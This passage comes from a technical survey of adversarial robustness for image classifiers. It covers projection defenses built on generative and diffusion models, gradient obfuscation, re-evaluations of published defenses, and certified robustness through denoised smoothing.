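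Two layers of such units can reproduce the nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the first layer computes the distance dⱼ from x to each training example j. A unit in the second layer stores the value 2 for every positive example and 0.5 for every negative one. Each positive example contributes |dⱼ − 2|, which is at least 1, and each negative example contributes |dⱼ − 0.5|, which is at most 0.5. The unit outputs the largest of these values, which is 2 minus the distance to the nearest positive example. Another unit does the same for the negative class. Half the difference between the two outputs is the nearest-neighbour certificate (D − η)/2.

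Networks of this kind can therefore match the largest possible L-infinity margin on the training set. Whether they generalise better than the nearest-neighbour rule depends on training, which is difficult because a unit's output depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference. At each step, the gradient is usually nonzero for just one of the unit's stored values.

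## Learned projections onto the data

The nearest-neighbour rule does poorly on photographs because a new picture rarely has a close neighbour among the stored examples. A generative model, a network trained to produce pictures that resemble its training data, can fill the gaps between the stored examples. The projection step then replaces the input with a nearby picture that the model could have produced, and an ordinary classifier labels that picture.

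### The ideal projection and its conditions

Many generative models contain a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into a picture G(z). The generator's range is the set of all pictures it can produce. Given an input x, the ideal projection step finds the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖ and passes G(z) to the classifier. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) calls this method "invert and classify". Its version also rejects x if the search finds no picture within distance η of it.

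Suppose a clean input x lies within η of the range and an attacker moves it by at most ε to x′. By the 2ε lemma, the projection of x′ is at most 2ε + η from x, and so at most 2η + 2ε from the projection of x. A proof of robustness at x therefore needs three things:

- **Coverage:** x lies in the range or very close to it.
- **Exact search:** the step finds the nearest picture in the range.
- **Separation:** the classifier gives the correct label to every picture in the range within 2η + 2ε of the projection of x.

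The rejection rule can replace exact search, because if the step accepts both x and x′, their projections are at most 2η + ε apart, however it found them. But if the search fails on a clean picture, the step rejects it.

Most of these methods minimise L2 distance. For an L-infinity attacker on MNIST, this raises the 2ε bound to 56ε, because changing each of the 784 pixels by ε moves an image 28ε in L2 distance. Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart in L2 distance, so the argument cannot cover all digits for ε above 0.05.

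### How real models approximate the projection

An autoencoder replaces the search with a single pass through two networks, one that compresses the input into a code and one that turns the code back into a picture. MagNet, a defense from 2017, trains such a pair to move altered pictures back toward natural ones. However, the result is not guaranteed to be the nearest picture in the range.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) does search, using the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. For each input, Defense-GAN improves several random codes by gradient descent and keeps the best result. *PixelDefend*, from the same year, uses a model that assigns a probability to each picture, and searches the epsilon-ball around the input for a very probable one.

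Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise from pictures in many small steps. A diffusion purifier such as DiffPure (2022) first adds noise, which turns x into

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

and then lets the model remove it. A smaller α means more noise. The noise should drown the perturbation but leave the subject recognisable.

This is a random, softened form of nearest-point projection. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, cite a formula for the ideal case. Let z now be the noisy picture divided by √α, and let p(u) be the probability density of natural pictures at u. A perfect model returns the picture u with a probability density proportional to

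p(u) · exp(−α‖u − z‖₂² / (2(1 − α))).

The projection returns only natural pictures, and is more likely to return those closer to z in L2 distance. When there is little noise, it almost always returns a picture very near the closest one.

Energy-based models work similarly. They assign each picture a number, its energy, which is low for likely pictures. The purifier takes many small steps toward lower energy and adds a little noise at each step.

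### Where the conditions fail

Learned projections cover the data imperfectly, since purifying even a clean image lowers accuracy. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used 510 CIFAR-10 images, of which a standard network classified 95.1% correctly. After a single purification, accuracy was 89.0% with DiffPure, 85.7% with another diffusion purifier and 72.2% with an energy-based model. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that adding more noise lowers clean accuracy further, but adding too little makes the purifier easier to attack.

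How well a diffusion purifier protects a classifier also depends on the images the purifier was trained on. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a purifier trained on pictures of food, accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 7.7%, compared with 35.5% for a purifier trained on CIFAR-10.

The search is also unreliable. Samangouei and colleagues call their minimisation problem "highly non-convex", so gradient descent can get stuck far from the best code. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* shows this for points on two interlocking half-circles, one per class. An ideal projection would return each point to its original position after a perturbation of 0.2 at a right angle to the curve. The actual search ended an average of 0.65 from that position, sometimes because it had started on the wrong curve. Training a separate model on each class and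 starting a search in each class reduced the average distance to 0.15.

A more basic reason separation fails is that a generator is usually continuous and accepts any code. As the code changes gradually from that of a 4 to that of a 9, every picture along the way belongs to the range, and the classifier's label changes somewhere. The range therefore contains pictures that are arbitrarily close together but get different labels. The same paper proves that if the codes form fewer clusters than the data have separate pieces, a continuous generator must produce some pictures between the pieces with appreciable probability. Giving each class its own cluster of codes makes such pictures rare, but they remain in the range because the paper's clusters are Gaussian and have no edges. The result of a nearest-point search does not depend on how rare they are.

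Such bridges between classes do harm only if they pass close to real inputs, as they do on MNIST. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found adversarial examples inside the range of Defense-GAN's generator. A perfect projection would return them unchanged, and its accuracy under this attack would be 0%. The attack's L2 limit of about 4 is more than the distance between the closest images of a 4 and a 9, so the limit was too large for a few digits.

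### Hidden gradients

If these conditions fail, the step may still be robust, and researchers then have to rely on attacks. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defense can make it useless:

- The step is flat or jumps, as rounding does, so the gradient is zero or does not exist.
- The step is random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not suit the next.
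- The step is a long chain of computations, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

A projection step can hinder gradient-based attacks without moving the decision boundary. For example, rounding every pixel to the nearest millionth makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but it changes the robust radius of a linear classifier by at most half a millionth. Samangouei and colleagues list the difficulty of gradient-based attacks among the advantages of Defense-GAN. Athalye and colleagues answer such arguments by saying that a defense is not more robust just because it takes longer to attack.

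A single gradient step should not do better than many, attacks without access to the network should not beat white-box ones, and an attack with no size limit should always succeed. Failing any of these checks suggests gradient obfuscation, but passing them all does not rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the usual list of five warning signs does not cover every case.

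#### The 2018 re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no proof of it. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, using smooth approximations and averages over random draws, while staying within the limits stated for each defense. The table shows the defenses that altered the input before an ordinarily trained classifier.

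| Defense | Images and limit | Accuracy claimed under attack | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Best of five image transformations | ImageNet, L2 | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 of about 4 | 96% | 55% |

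The 32.8% includes only images that the network originally classified correctly. Thermometer encoding converts each pixel into one bit per threshold. Its claimed accuracy when combined with adversarial training was 80%, but this fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% at the same limit, so adding the encoding reduced robustness. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network brought no improvement.

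Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy only because its search was poor. When a picture was already in the generator's range, gradient descent did not reliably return it unchanged, so it disrupted attacks that a perfect projection would have let through. Jalal and colleagues later searched for attacks among the generator's own pictures and reduced accuracy to 3% under the same limit.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite these failures as a reason to prefer steps that can be analysed, and report that their sparsifying front end withstands the 2018 techniques.

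### Diffusion purifiers under stronger tests

Diffusion purifiers run a long, random chain of computations, and computing their exact gradients the ordinary way takes too much memory. DiffPure's original evaluation therefore used approximate gradients and reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned whether attacks designed for adversarially trained networks were the right test. With exact gradients, *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.8% for DiffPure, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate of 46.8%.

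Du and colleagues saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which roughly doubles the running time. They averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each image. "Stand-in gradients" are the gradients used in the 2018 re-evaluations, computed as if the purifier left the image unchanged.

| Purifier | Images, ε | No attack | Earlier published figure | Stand-in gradients | Exact gradients |
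|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.3% | 70.6% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Diffusion in discrete steps (DDPM) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 90.8% | 54.7% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.5% | 54.9% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 classifier | ImageNet, 4/255 | 77% | 40.9% | – | 22% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 classifier | ImageNet, 4/255 | 81% | 44.4% | – | 34% |

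The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because they use the same images and differ mainly in the gradients. For DiffPure, the change in gradients alone accounts for 44 percentage points. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that the stand-in gradient no longer fits because diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean pictures, while blurring and JPEG compression leave them nearly unchanged. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images and have a standard error of four to five points.

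At 8/255, DiffPure is therefore much more robust than an undefended network, but it falls well short of the 75.28% accuracy that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison kept under AutoAttack. All these figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. Current evaluations also differ in rigour. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, uses exact gradients where possible and a shortened denoising process elsewhere.

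#### What counts as a success against a random defense

Suppose each purification of an altered picture independently has a 20% chance of leading to a wrong label. The defense then passes a single test 80% of the time. An attacker who can submit the picture ten times has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of failing every time, while a majority vote over 50 purifications is almost always right. Whether the defense counts as robust on this picture therefore depends on how it is tested.

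This choice has distorted results in both directions. *DiffAttack* reported that its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, averaged over 50 purifications of each altered image, and got 61.6%. They warn that stopping at the first random failure makes an attack look stronger than it is. Kassis and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of several purifications fails, because an attacker such as a spammer can try again. By this measure, and with corrected gradients, accuracy fell below 17.19%. A majority vote restored part of the robustness against norm-bounded attacks.

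Kassis and colleagues also defeated the majority vote, bringing accuracy close to 0% with smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. *TARO* (2026) confirms 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 and claims that its own purifier is much more robust. A measure of visual similarity, rather than an epsilon-ball, limits these changes, so the results provide little evidence about L-infinity robust error.

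#### Why the purifier does not remove the perturbation

A purifier's denoiser is a neural network that only approximates the formula for a perfect model. Kassis and colleagues therefore object to the idea, suggested by that formula, that a purifier can return only natural pictures. An attack through the whole system can look for inputs where the approximation is bad, and then the purifier itself produces the misleading picture. Their theorem describes what such an attack optimises, but the evidence that it succeeds is experimental.

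Other measurements support this. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also gave the attacker the purifier's random numbers, and found that diffusion purifiers mostly avoid harmful directions by chance and have little ability to remove a perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purification rarely restores the original input and more often smooths the perturbation into a weaker, consistent change.

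### Denoising with a proof

Denoised smoothing uses almost the same components but provides a certificate. It is randomized smoothing in which a denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the input before the classifier labels it. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) explains that plain randomized smoothing needs a classifier that works on noisy images, while adding a denoiser makes ordinary classifiers usable. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser.

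The proof treats denoiser and classifier as a single unknown function. Suppose this function returns label A for noisy copies of x with probability p. For noisy copies of any input at L2 distance r from x, it then returns A with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. This exceeds 1/2 as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the earlier L2 certificate with p_B = 1 − p. As *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes, p must be above 1/2.

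The proof does not require coverage, exact search or separation, and it holds whether or not an attacker can compute gradients. Denoisers sometimes change what a picture shows, and *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) deals with these "hallucinated" images. Such mistakes lower p and shrink the radius, but they cannot make the certificate false.

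The same proof covers a majority vote over diffusion purifications, if the purifier uses the input only through its noisy copy. It does not cover guided purifiers, which also compare the result with the original input while denoising. The noisy copy is √α(x + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ = √((1 − α)/α), so α = 0.9 corresponds to σ = 1/3 on the model's pixel scale. The proof is consistent with the finding that voting restores some robustness against norm-bounded attacks.

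The number of samples limits the certified radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can conclude with a 0.1% risk of error that p is at least 0.99993. The certified radius is then 3.8σ, the largest that this many samples can give.

The √n loss makes the L-infinity certificates small. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the L2 radius is 0.64, which guarantees an L-infinity radius of 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.4/255 on 224 × 224 colour images from ImageNet. Certifying the usual 4/255 on those ImageNet images would take an L2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, that would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to white.

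Better denoisers have not eliminated the loss of accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) states that smoothing can still certify robustness only to small attacks and makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. Kassis and colleagues add that smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies of each input, which they consider impractical.
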